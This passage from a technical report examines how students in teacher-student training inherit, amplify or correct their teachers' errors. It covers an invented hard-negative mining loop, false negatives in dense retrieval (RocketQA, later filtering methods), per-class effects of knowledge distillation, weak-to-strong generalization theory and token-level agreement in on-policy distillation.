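| 0 | 10,100 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 24.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 3,020 | 97.0% | 5.0% | 49.7% | 70% |
| 2 | 1,204 | 98.8% | 4.4% | 74.8% | 82% |
| 3 | 601 | 99.4% | 4.5% | 89.9% | 89% |
| 4 | 336 | 99.7% | 4.7% | 96.4% | 94% |

The student's true error falls for two rounds and then rises, while its agreement with the teacher keeps increasing. At round 2 the student's error is 4.4%, lower than the teacher's 5%. With further rounds it rises back towards 5%, where the student would make exactly the same mistakes as the teacher.

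The turning point has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the share of correct labels the student learns per round, $b$ the share of wrong ones, and $p$ the proportion of wrong labels among the mined cases. The round fixes student errors in proportion to $a(1-p)$ and adds teacher errors in proportion to $bp$. So it lowers the true error only while

$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With these rates the limit is two thirds. The mined set is below that limit at round 1 (49.7%) and above it at round 2 (74.8%), so the third pass does more harm than good.

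Engineers who have only the teacher's labels can't tell that round 2 is the best. Measured against those labels, the student's error falls from 10.1% to 3.0%, 1.2%, 0.6% and 0.3%, so every round looks better than the last. To find the best round, the engineers need labels from people, and how many they need depends on which cases they sample.

The round-4 student makes less than half as many errors as the first student, but it shares nearly all of them with the teacher. At the start, about a quarter of the student's errors were also the teacher's (2,500 of 10,100). By round 4, all but 12 of roughly 4,690 were. A company that planned to catch the student's errors by having the teacher check some of its answers would now catch almost none.

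### Which assumptions carry the result

In this example, the share of wrong labels among mined cases grows, and the true error rises in later rounds, because the student learns wrong labels more slowly than correct ones. If it learned both equally fast, that share would stay at 24.8% in every round, and the true error would fall steadily towards 5%. The student would still drift, repeating more of the teacher's errors each round, because it would still be training on the teacher's labels.

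Scattered mistakes are probably slower to learn than correct labels, but the student may learn the consistent errors of a blind spot just as quickly, or more quickly. Suppose the rates are reversed, so that the student learns 40% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. After one round, the share of mined cases with wrong labels falls from 24.8% to 9.9%, but the student now repeats 90% of the teacher's errors. The share falls because the student has learned most of the wrong labels, and cases where it agrees with the teacher are no longer mined.

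The concentration of errors also depends on the starting student. If the student had already trained on the teacher's labels and repeated 90% of the teacher's errors, mining by disagreement would select only 500 wrong labels alongside the 7,600 correct ones. That share, 6.2%, is barely above the teacher's overall error rate. In this case, a low share of wrong labels in the mined set would indicate that the student had already learned most of the teacher's errors.

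The example also keeps the learning rates constant, even though the cases left after three rounds are those the student has repeatedly failed to learn. It assumes that the student forgets nothing and that a label changes the student's answer only on its own case. Real students generalize, which could speed up learning from both correct and incorrect labels. The exact round at which the error reverses direction is therefore a poor guide to real training. The enrichment at round 0 is more reliable because it depends only on the counts and Bayes' rule.

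A filter can have the same effect when a model writes its own questions. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that keeping questions with moderate agreement among their answers raised the share of invalid questions from 60.5% to 72.4% in R-Zero's fifth round. The most thorough measurements come from search engines.

### Hard negatives in search

A search engine based on dense retrieval turns each question and passage into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. It learns from questions, each paired with a relevant passage (the positive) and several irrelevant ones (the negatives). MS MARCO, a widely used training collection, contains questions from Bing's search logs and 8.8 million passages. Annotators looked at only a few passages per question and marked an average of 1.1 as relevant. Training treats every other passage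 as irrelevant.

No model supplied that default label, so this isn't a teacher–student loop yet. But the default has the same effect as a teacher that always marks relevant passages as irrelevant if no annotator looked at them. Retrieval researchers call such passages false negatives.

Treating a random unlabelled passage as irrelevant is almost always right. Even if every question had 100 unlabelled relevant passages, a random draw would hit one about once in 88,000 tries. Mining makes this error much more likely, because hard negatives are usually the passages that the retriever ranks highest, minus the labelled positive, and a good retriever ranks relevant passages highly. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions by hand and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. Rowley and his co-authors mined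 pictures that contained no faces, so their negatives were correct, but a search engine has no equivalent set of passages to mine.

The loss function then makes these wrong labels count heavily. For a question $q$ with positive $p^+$ and negatives $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_m$, Qu and colleagues' retriever minimizes

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p^-_j)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two vectors. The gradient with respect to a negative's score $s(q,p^-_j)$ is that negative's own share of the total in the denominator. Training therefore pushes hardest on the negatives that score highest. If an unlabelled relevant passage scores as high as the labelled one, training pushes it down and pulls the labelled one up, though both answer the question.

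### How RocketQA filtered its negatives

Qu and colleagues used a stronger model, a cross-encoder, to decide which hard negatives to trust when training their retriever, a dual-encoder. The dual-encoder encodes questions and passages separately, so it can compute the passage vectors in advance and search millions of them quickly. The cross-encoder reads the question and the passage together, which is more accurate but far too slow to run on a whole collection. In this report's terms, the cross-encoder is the teacher and the dual-encoder is the student. Training has four steps.

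1. Train a first dual-encoder. Its negatives are passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch, gathered from up to eight processors to get more of them ("cross-batch negatives").
2. Train the cross-encoder on the labelled positives and on negatives drawn at random from the first dual-encoder's top 1,000 passages.
3. Train a second dual-encoder with hard negatives from the first one's top passages, but keep only passages to which the cross-encoder gives a score below 0.1.
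4. Have the cross-encoder label passages for new questions that no person has annotated, with scores above 0.9 counting as positive and scores below 0.1 as negative. Train a third dual-encoder on these pseudo-labels together with the original data.

On MS MARCO, they report MRR@10. Each question scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged and here multiplied by 100. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google's logs, they report the percentage of questions with an answer in the top five passages.

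| Training | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Natural Questions, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-batch negatives only | 33.32 | 68.9 |
| Unfiltered hard negatives | 26.03 | 68.0 |
| Filtered hard negatives | 36.38 | 73.2 |
| Filtered hard negatives and pseudo-labels | 37.02 | 74.0 |

On MS MARCO, unfiltered mining made the retriever 7.3 points worse than no mining, while filtered mining made it 3.1 points better. So the hard cases were useful, and the drop came from wrong labels. On Natural Questions, the unfiltered negatives lowered the retriever's score by less than a point.

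In one of the paper's examples, the question is "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", and the retriever's second-ranked passage converts 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz. Annotators hadn't labelled that passage, so unfiltered mining would have used it as a negative. The filter removed it and kept the 14th-ranked passage, which mentions megahertz and gigahertz as measures of processor speed but doesn't give the conversion.

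Qu and colleagues checked some of the filtered labels by hand and found over 90% correct. If that holds for the negatives alone, and if 70% of the unfiltered candidates were false negatives, filtering cut the odds of a wrong label from 7:3 to less than 1:9. The cross-encoder must then have kept genuine negatives at least 21 times as often as false ones.

This is a little surprising, since the cross-encoder had also trained on unfiltered negatives. A likely explanation is that its negatives came from anywhere in the top 1,000, a milder selection than the one it later judged. Most passages that far down are irrelevant, so the cross-encoder's training labels were much cleaner than the 70% figure suggests.

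Unfiltered mining doesn't always do this much damage. *Remining Hard Negatives* describes ANCE as sampling negatives from the retriever's own top results and refreshing them during training. ANCE has no such filter, and Qu and colleagues list its MS MARCO score as 33.0. *Condenser* (2021) reports that its retriever improved with unfiltered mined negatives, and conjectures that a better retriever finds better negatives. If so, the 7.3-point loss depends on which model mined the negatives and how. Both systems also differ from RocketQA in other ways, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

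MS MARCO's evaluation questions are labelled as sparsely as its training questions, so a retriever loses points when it ranks an unlabelled relevant passage first. A large drop like the one to 26.03 is still good evidence of harm, but small differences on this test may partly reflect which relevant passages the annotators happened to see.

### Later ways of handling false negatives

The simplest later filter is a score ceiling. *NV-Embed* (2024) has a teacher retriever score every candidate and rejects any that score above 95% of the labelled positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the ceiling is 0.76. An unlabelled relevant passage that scores 0.78 is rejected, but one that scores 0.70 stays in the training data as a negative. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a family of models that search images of document pages, still uses the same rule. *SimANS* (2022) samples negatives of medium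 difficulty, on the assumption that the hardest candidates are often false negatives and the easiest teach the retriever little.

A teacher can pass on its mistakes through such a filter even if the student never sees its scores. In *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter teacher choose negatives under the 95% rule for two smaller students. They compared training on the teacher's scores with training on a bare label that marks one document as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. The bare label did at least as well for both students, and they conclude that the teacher's contribution on this data was its choice of negatives. So if the teacher underrates a relevant document, the filter can keep it as a negative, and the student learns the mistake from the label.

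Another approach is to drop the labels and train the student on the teacher's scores for the whole list of passages. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) notes that this needs no filter, because the loss no longer divides passages into positives and negatives. A false negative does no harm if the teacher scores it highly, but if the teacher scores it low, the training data contains nothing to correct that score.

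For *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish retrieval model trained in this way, a teacher scores one positive and seven hard negatives per question, and the developers track how often it ranks the positive first. They treat a fall in that rate as the earliest sign that false negatives are entering the training data. This check can catch false negatives that the teacher recognizes as relevant, but the rate stays high if the teacher underrates them. The check also loses most of its value if the same teacher has already filtered the data. In Dubovikov and colleagues' filtered data, the teacher's top document was the labelled positive in 99.9% of cases, almost entirely because the filter had removed anything that scored higher.

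More recent work uses language models to read the negatives and correct the labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini scan the hard negatives in seven training sets and GPT-4o review the ones it flagged. GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 training questions in MS MARCO, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. The proportion was about a third in Natural Questions and under 3% in SciDocsRR, a set built from scientific papers.

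Thakur and colleagues then trained a retriever on each version of the data and tested it on 16 datasets from BEIR, a search benchmark. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of detected false negatives | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 |
| Discard the whole training question | 0.506 |
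| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 |

Relabelling false negatives improved results more than removing them, presumably because a relevant passage near the labelled one is useful as a positive. Discarding whole questions made results slightly worse, probably because most questions in the largest dataset had at least one false negative, so discarding them also removed good data. The gains are small compared with RocketQA's, but the starting data and the test were different.

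### When the stronger model is wrong

A filter can reject a genuine hard negative, which deprives the student of a useful example, or pass a false negative, which leaves a wrong label in the training set. The second mistake is harder to detect because the default label now matches the stronger model's judgment. Far fewer false negatives remain after RocketQA's filter, but the cross-encoder wrongly scored all of them below 0.1, so running it again won't find them.

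Thakur and colleagues have some evidence that such blind spots are common. They tested six rerankers, models that reorder search results and often serve as teachers, on whether they ranked the false negatives found by GPT-4o above the other negatives. On two of the four datasets, even the best rerankers ranked only 52.5% and 63.8% of them correctly. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the rerankers had trained on these same datasets, false negatives included. If so, the rerankers would have learned the same mistake that engineers want them to remove. The reranker they retrained on relabelled data improved by 0.8 points on BEIR, about the same as the 0.7-point gain for the retriever above, which doesn't fit well with the idea that cross-encoders are largely immune to bad labels.

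GPT-4o also makes mistakes when judging relevance. Three human assessors judged 670 of the question–passage pairs, and Thakur and colleagues measured how well the models agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o scored 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini 0.32. In one error, GPT-4o marked a passage about *Food & Wine* as relevant to the question "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?" *Food & Wine* is a food magazine, but the question doesn't ask about it.

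*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how a weaker filter affects the student. A language model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, or marks the passage as having no answer, and then ranks the extracts. The method relabels a negative as a positive if its extract ranks above the labelled positive's, and drops it if the extract ranks below. Negatives with no answer stay as negatives. Choi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 as the filter, with ten hard negatives per question. The table gives results for the smallest and largest; the unfiltered baseline is again 0.508.

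| Filtering model | Kappa with people | Negatives relabelled per question | Negatives removed per question | Retriever's nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.373 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.521 |

Filtering with the smaller model made the retriever worse than using no filter. The smaller model relabelled almost twice as many negatives as the larger one, leaving only three of the original ten instead of about six. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse result to the model wrongly relabelling passages as positives and discarding informative negatives.

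The gap in kappa between the two models is small, and with 500 judged pairs the sampling error on each value is roughly 0.04, so kappa would have predicted poorly which model would help. The filter helped even at a kappa of only 0.373. A filter can be useful without agreeing closely with people, but its corrections must be right often enough to outweigh the good labels it spoils.

The ranking prompt tells the model to work out the likely answer from its own knowledge and to rank extracts that contradict it lower, which could turn a false belief of the model into a label. As a safeguard, the prompt also forbids ranking any extract above the labelled positive unless the two give the same answer, so promotions depend on a label that usually came from a person. The safeguard fails when that label is wrong. In one case that Thakur and colleagues found, the labelled passage dates the founding of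 the premier ice hockey league to 1997, while the supposed negative correctly gives 1917.

Choi and colleagues could see that Qwen3-8B had done harm because BEIR's relevance labels don't come from that model. If they had also used it to label the test set, the retriever trained on its corrections might well have scored best.

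## Does a student copy, amplify or correct its teacher's errors?

In the invented loop, the student learned 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones in each round, and those two rates determined when its true error began to rise. No single pair of rates fits the experiments on real models. Some students repeat nearly all of their teacher's errors, some do worse than the teacher on its weakest classes, and some end up more accurate than the teacher.

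Accuracy alone can't tell these outcomes apart. Let $e$ be the teacher's error rate, $c$ the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects, and $n$ the share of the teacher's right answers that the student gets wrong. The student's error rate is then

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,n$$

On a yes/no task with $e = 0.05$, a student with $c = 0.4$ and $n = 0.02$ has an error rate of 4.9%, and so does a student with $c = 0.02$ and $n = 0$. Both are slightly better than the teacher, but the first repeats 60% of its errors and the second 98%. Few studies report $c$ and $n$. Most report only accuracy, at best broken down by class, so readers usually have to infer how many errors the student inherited.

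### How closely students copy

In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained a student that copied its teacher almost perfectly, including most of its errors. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, had a test accuracy of 84–86%. The student, an identical network, learned only from the teacher's probabilities on all 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to 697,932 other images of handwritten characters. With enough images, it gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of the test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on at least 14% of those digits, the student repeated about 93% or more of the teacher's errors, even if every disagreement fell on one of them.

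Students copied their teachers much less closely on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues used self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture, in this case a 56-layer image classifier called ResNet-56. With a small distillation set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. When they added synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A student that matched its teacher on every image would have the same accuracy, so a student has to disagree with its teacher on some images to be more accurate.

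Closer agreement with the teacher sometimes helps the student. When the teacher was an average of three ResNet-56 networks, closer agreement slightly raised the student's accuracy, presumably because a more accurate teacher passes on more right answers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), unlike Stanton and colleagues, found a strong positive correlation between agreement and the student's gain in self-distillation with smaller datasets. A student trained on little data probably gains more from the teacher's right answers than it loses from the wrong ones.

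High agreement can also arise without any copying. Stanton and colleagues point out that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases. They therefore recommend distilling a control student from an independent teacher and measuring how often it agrees with the original teacher. The same control would help with inherited errors, because two models can independently make the same mistake on a confusing picture. Shared errors are evidence of copying only to the extent that the student shares more of them with the teacher than the control student does.

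*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) gives evidence that students can copy some of a teacher's weaknesses without becoming more accurate. It distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 with three methods and kept students whose accuracy (69.23% to 70.05%) was close to that of a student trained without the teacher (70.03%). It then tested them on images altered to fool the ResNet-50. The images fooled the distilled students more often than they fooled the independent student.

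### Better on average, worse on the weakest classes

A student amplifies its teacher's errors when it does worse than the teacher on the kinds of input that the teacher handles badly. The main evidence comes from *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021), which broke down the gains from distillation by class. It compared each distilled student with a student of the same design trained on true labels.

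The effect was clearest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Self-distillation with a ResNet-34 raised average accuracy by 0.42 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.60 points. Results on smaller datasets were mixed. Lukasik and colleagues made the long-tailed versions by removing training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest.

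| Data | Change in average accuracy | Change on the worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-34) | +0.42 | −2.60 (ten worst) |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.55 | +0.90 (single worst) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (single worst) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | +1.92 | +4.40 (single worst) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | +2.17 | −1.46 (ten worst) |

(One of the paper's tables gives the −1.46 as the change for the single worst class. Its fuller results show that the figure belongs to the ten worst classes, where accuracy fell from 2.33% to 0.87%. The single worst class was at zero with or without distillation.)

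A class's rarity alone doesn't predict whether distillation will harm it, since distillation improved the worst class of long-tailed CIFAR-10 more than the average. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a model can learn some classes from a few examples, and that distillation then helps with those classes too.

The ImageNet figure of 2.60 points is imprecise, because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so 2.60 points over ten classes is 13 images. Each model also has its own ten worst classes. But accuracy on the ten worst classes fell in all six combinations of teacher and student tested, by 0.43 to 3.80 points, which would be unlikely if distillation had no effect.

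To find the cause, they measured the teacher's margin on test images, which is its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class:

$$\gamma(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(x)$$

If a teacher gives the true class 0.1 and a wrong class 0.7, the margin is −0.6. A negative margin means the teacher is wrong, and a large negative one means it is confidently wrong. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the average margin was negative, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. The student also gave the true class less probability in all ten groups, including those where its accuracy improved.

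This comparison with the teacher is the paper's evidence for amplification. The changes in the table are differences between two students, so they measure how learning from a teacher affects accuracy when true labels are available. A class can lose accuracy in that comparison even if the distilled student still does better on it than the teacher. Lukasik and colleagues also did not count how often the student and teacher gave the same wrong answer, so some of the extra errors may be the student's own.

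In these experiments, the student picked up the teacher's errors indirectly. A large network usually fits its own training images, so the probabilities the student learned from were mostly right about the true class. The student learned to generalize like the teacher and then failed on the same kinds of test image. In a mining loop, the teacher's wrong answers are in the student's training data, which should make them easier to learn.

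Lukasik and colleagues also tested distillation on UCI Adult, a set of about 48,000 census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. The teacher was a forest of 500 decision trees and the student a single tree. Distillation raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes, by 3.10 points (from 76.2% to 79.3%). Among Asian and Pacific Islander men, accuracy fell by 5.94 points for those with low incomes but rose by 19.6 points for those with high incomes. The paper's summary gives the 5.94-point fall as the result for Asian men, without mentioning that it covers only those with low incomes.

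The same pattern holds across the dataset. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on people with high incomes and fell by 1.2 points on those with low incomes. The distilled tree therefore seems to predict high incomes more readily, which leads to more errors on people with low incomes. This harms them if the prediction matters to them, but without the teacher's accuracy on each group, it's hard to call the errors inherited. Some groups are also tiny. Accuracy fell by 66.7 points on high-income American Indian and Eskimo women, which could be two people out of three.

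More recently, *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2025) also reported that distillation affects classes unevenly, and found that a higher temperature makes the student treat similar inputs more alike.

### Trusting the teacher less on some classes

Lukasik and colleagues' remedy is to reduce the teacher's influence on classes that it handles badly. In place of a single weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's probabilities, they give each class $y$ its own:

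$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\left[p_y(x) - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} p_{y'}(x)\right]\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of classes, and the expectation is an average over held-out images of class $y$. With 100 classes, $\alpha_y$ is close to the teacher's average probability for the true class. If that average is 0.1, the weight is about 0.09, so the student learns the class almost entirely from the true labels.

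Their other method changes the penalties for particular confusions. Mistaking class $y$ for class $y'$ carries a factor of $\alpha_{y'}/\alpha_y$. If the weights are 0.1 for a hard class and 0.8 for an easy one, the factor is 8 for mistaking the hard class for the easy one and 1/8 for the reverse. This method did well on ordinary CIFAR-100, but training diverged on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and long-tailed ImageNet. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to weights estimated from very few held-out images. The ratio also grows without limit as $\alpha_y$ approaches zero.

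The per-class weights were more reliable. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the ten worst classes.

| Data | True labels only | Ordinary distillation | Per-class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.31 / 52.12 | 75.24 / 54.65 | 75.43 / 56.42 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 43.22 / 2.33 | 45.39 / 0.87 | 48.57 / 4.20 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 76.38 / 23.64 | 76.35 / 22.02 | 76.57 / 23.22 |

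Shuffling the weights among the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 56.6% to 53.1%, so it matters which classes get the low weights. Dropping the teacher for the hardest tenth of classes gave 55.8%, with an error range that overlaps the full method's.

A mining loop can't easily use this remedy. The formula needs held-out true labels to set the weights, and the loss needs a true label to fall back on. A newly mined case has neither a known class nor a trusted label. Weighting by class may also be too coarse. In the messaging example, the teacher is right about nearly all harmless messages, so "harmless" would get a high weight even though the teacher mislabels almost every joke like the one about the finale.

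*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) trains the student directly to do well on its worst class. But the objective uses the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels, so a student could score well on it while repeating the teacher's mistakes.

### Classes that lose accuracy for another reason

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Teach Less, Learn More* that engineers can't predict the damage to a student from the teacher's accuracy on each class. They examined 26 distillation methods with five teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100 and found that distilled students were less accurate on some classes than the same students trained without a teacher. They call these classes undistillable, and typically 10% to 50% of classes were. In one pair, 52 of the 100 classes lost accuracy although average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 73.08%.

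Zhu and colleagues plotted the change in each class's accuracy against the student's original accuracy on that class, then against the teacher's. They found almost no relationship with either, so these classes were not simply the hard ones.

Agreement with the teacher was a better guide, since classes on which distillation reduced it tended to lose accuracy (correlations were between 0.67 and 0.74 in three pairs). These losses therefore look like failures to copy a mostly correct teacher. Lukasik and colleagues' negative margins indicate the opposite problem, in which the student follows a teacher that is wrong. Both problems reduce accuracy on particular classes, so class accuracies alone don't show which one occurred.

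These counts are noisy because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and retraining a network changes its accuracy on individual classes by chance. Even if distillation had no effect, accuracy would fall on about half of the classes, so 52 out of 100 isn't much evidence by itself. On ImageNet, 127 classes lost more than 4 points, but 4 points is only two images in a class.

Two other results make it more likely that the effect is real. When Zhu and colleagues paired one small student with teachers of different sizes, the largest teacher produced nearly three times as many undistillable classes as the smallest. They also tracked each class's distillation loss on validation data and stopped using the teacher for a class once its loss stopped falling. This raised average accuracy from 73.08% to 75.53% in the teacher–student pair with 52 undistillable classes. Like Lukasik and colleagues'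 weights, this method relies on true labels when it doesn't use the teacher.

### How distillation can remove errors

Students tend to exaggerate their teacher's confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the process behind this can also make a student more accurate than its teacher.

Their argument starts with linear regression trained by gradient descent. Data vary more along some directions than others, and these directions are called eigendirections. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is large when the data vary a lot along it. Gradient descent fits the strong directions first: after training for a time $t$, the model has covered a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the distance to a full fit. The student's target is the teacher's partial fit, and it covers only part of that distance in turn. If the teacher trains for time $t_T$ and the student for $t_S$, the student's fraction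 of the full fit is

$$\left(1-e^{-\lambda t_S}\right)\left(1-e^{-\lambda t_T}\right)$$

If the teacher and student each train for one unit of time, the teacher covers 95% of the distance along a strong direction with $\lambda = 3$, and the student covers 90%. Along a weak direction with $\lambda = 0.3$, the teacher covers 26% and the student only 7%. The student therefore loses most of what the teacher learned along the weak direction, but little of what the teacher learned along the strong one.

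This helps when the weak directions contain mostly noise. Patterns that many examples share tend to lie along strong directions, while isolated wrong labels lie along weak ones. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by mislabelling part of CIFAR-100. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student was about 3% more accurate than the teacher, which had the same design. In small neural networks trained on MNIST, the student also favored the strong directions more than the teacher did.

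The errors the student removed were scattered mistakes in the training labels, which the teacher had only partly learned. A blind spot is a consistent pattern across many inputs, so it should lie along a stronger direction, where the student follows the teacher closely. This is an inference from the theory, since nobody planted a systematic error in the experiment.

The same mechanism could explain the losses on rare classes. A class with few training images contributes little to the strong directions, so a student that discards weak directions would lose information about that class along with the noise. If this is right, Nagarajan and colleagues' gains and Lukasik and colleagues' losses have the same cause, and the outcome depends on whether the weak directions hold mistakes or correct but uncommon patterns.

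Nagarajan and colleagues also found a case where the effect does harm. They trained one ResNet-56 teacher that fitted all of CIFAR-100's training labels and another that fitted only half. The fully fitted teacher improved a student's accuracy, while the half-fitted one reduced it. Switching to the true labels midway through training helped with the half-fitted teacher and hurt with the other. They propose that an underfitted teacher hasn't converged along some important directions, and that the student falls even further short on them. In a mining loop, the teacher never trained on the cases in the pool, so its answers there are more like the half-fitted teacher's, and there are no true labels to switch to.

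### When correct neighbours outvote a wrong label

A student can correct its teacher more reliably if it has knowledge of its own. The usual example is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained a small model on a task, used it to label new data, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The larger model often did better than the small one.

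They summarized the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 70%, and the student scores 80% when trained on the teacher's labels but would score 90% with true labels, the student has recovered half of the gap. The usual explanation is that the student, which is the larger model, already represents the relevant distinction from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which distinction matters, and a few wrong labels don't change which one fits best.

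In most mining loops, the teacher is larger than the student, so the student has less knowledge to counter a wrong label. Trusted labels can partly make up for this. In *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained search-ranking students of the same size as their teachers and kept the human relevance labels in the loss, and the students outperformed the teachers.

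Without such labels, correction depends on how the teacher's errors are distributed among the inputs. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave conditions under which a student becomes more accurate than its pseudo-labels. The student must give similar inputs the same answer, and similar inputs must rarely have different true answers. The inputs must also satisfy expansion, meaning that any small set of cases from one class has a neighbourhood noticeably larger than the set itself. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a similar condition that requires wrongly labelled cases to have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

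A simplified count gives the idea. Let $U$ be a set of wrongly labelled cases and $N(U)$ the set of their correctly labelled neighbours, all with the same true answer. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, it has two options. It can repeat the errors, which makes it wrong on $N(U)$ too and puts it in conflict with $|N(U)|$ training labels. Or it can correct them and be in conflict with only the $|U|$ wrong labels. Training to fit the teacher's labels therefore favors correction when

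$$|N(U)| > |U|$$

Suppose a teacher labels fifty similar harmless jokes and gets one wrong. A student that treats the jokes alike matches 49 of the labels by calling them all harmless, so training pushes it to correct the error. If the teacher instead gets 48 wrong, calling them all harmless matches only two labels, so training pushes the student to amplify the errors by mislabeling the other two jokes as well.

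The way a teacher's errors are distributed can affect the student more than the error rate does. For example, a teacher might mislabel 20% of messages, and a student might sort those messages into groups of eleven similar ones and give each group its most common label. If the errors are independent, the student errs only when at least six of the eleven labels are wrong, which happens in about 1.2% of groups. If the errors fill whole groups, the student is wrong on 20% of messages, like the teacher. The teacher is 80% accurate in both cases, so engineers can't predict the student's error rate from the teacher's accuracy alone.

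A blind spot breaks the condition because its members are usually each other's nearest neighbours. Correctly labelled cases lie mostly around its edge, so the student might correct a few errors there but not in the middle. In the messaging example, the jokes also resemble real threats, which the teacher labels correctly. Because these threats are the closest correctly labelled cases outside the group, consistency between neighbours favours labelling the jokes as threats too.

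Mining can also break the condition for scattered errors. Suppose the student is already right on all fifty jokes and the teacher mislabels one. A rule that selects disagreements picks only that joke and leaves out the 49 correctly labelled ones that would have outweighed it. Their influence is lost unless similar cases remain elsewhere in the training set. In the invented loop, wrong labels rose from about a quarter of the mined cases at the start to about three quarters at round 2. If the errors were spread evenly among the mined cases, the most common label in a neighbourhood would usually be right at the start but wrong by round 2.

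### Agreement on attempts that fail

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which give one answer per case. Language models write answers of hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and recent work has examined whether agreement with a teacher at each token indicates a correct answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a problem, the teacher computes a probability for each token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

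Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, compared this signal with the correctness of the final answer. The student was Qwen3-8B, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the data were 1,024 attempts at maths problems. For each token, let $r$ be the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. Ma measured divergence as

$$d = e^{-r} - 1 + r$$

and counted a token as agreement when $d$ was at most 0.15. That allows the teacher's probability to be anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.65 times the student's. The table divides all the tokens by agreement and by the outcome of the attempt.

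| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student agree on the token | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| They diverge | 1.61% | 5.96% |

The teacher agreed with the student on 92% of tokens in failed attempts and 94% in successful ones, so agreement is almost useless for predicting whether an attempt will succeed. About two thirds of all tokens were agreements in failed attempts. These made up 73.4% of all agreements, which is close to the 73.8% of all tokens that failed attempts contained, partly because they were longer than successful ones.

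The result also does not show that distillation taught the student to fail, because Ma took these measurements before any training. Much of a maths solution is routine text that any competent model would continue the same way, even after a mistake. The teacher was also only slightly better than the student at these problems under the same conditions, solving 38.15% of them per attempt compared with the student's 36.23%.

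To allow for that, Ma repeated the measurement on 1,033 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student now solved 86.91%, and the tokens in failed attempts that the teacher agreed with dropped to 14.76% of all tokens. But the teacher still agreed with about 93% of the tokens in those attempts. A teacher that can solve a problem from the beginning may give little sign that the student has gone wrong halfway through.

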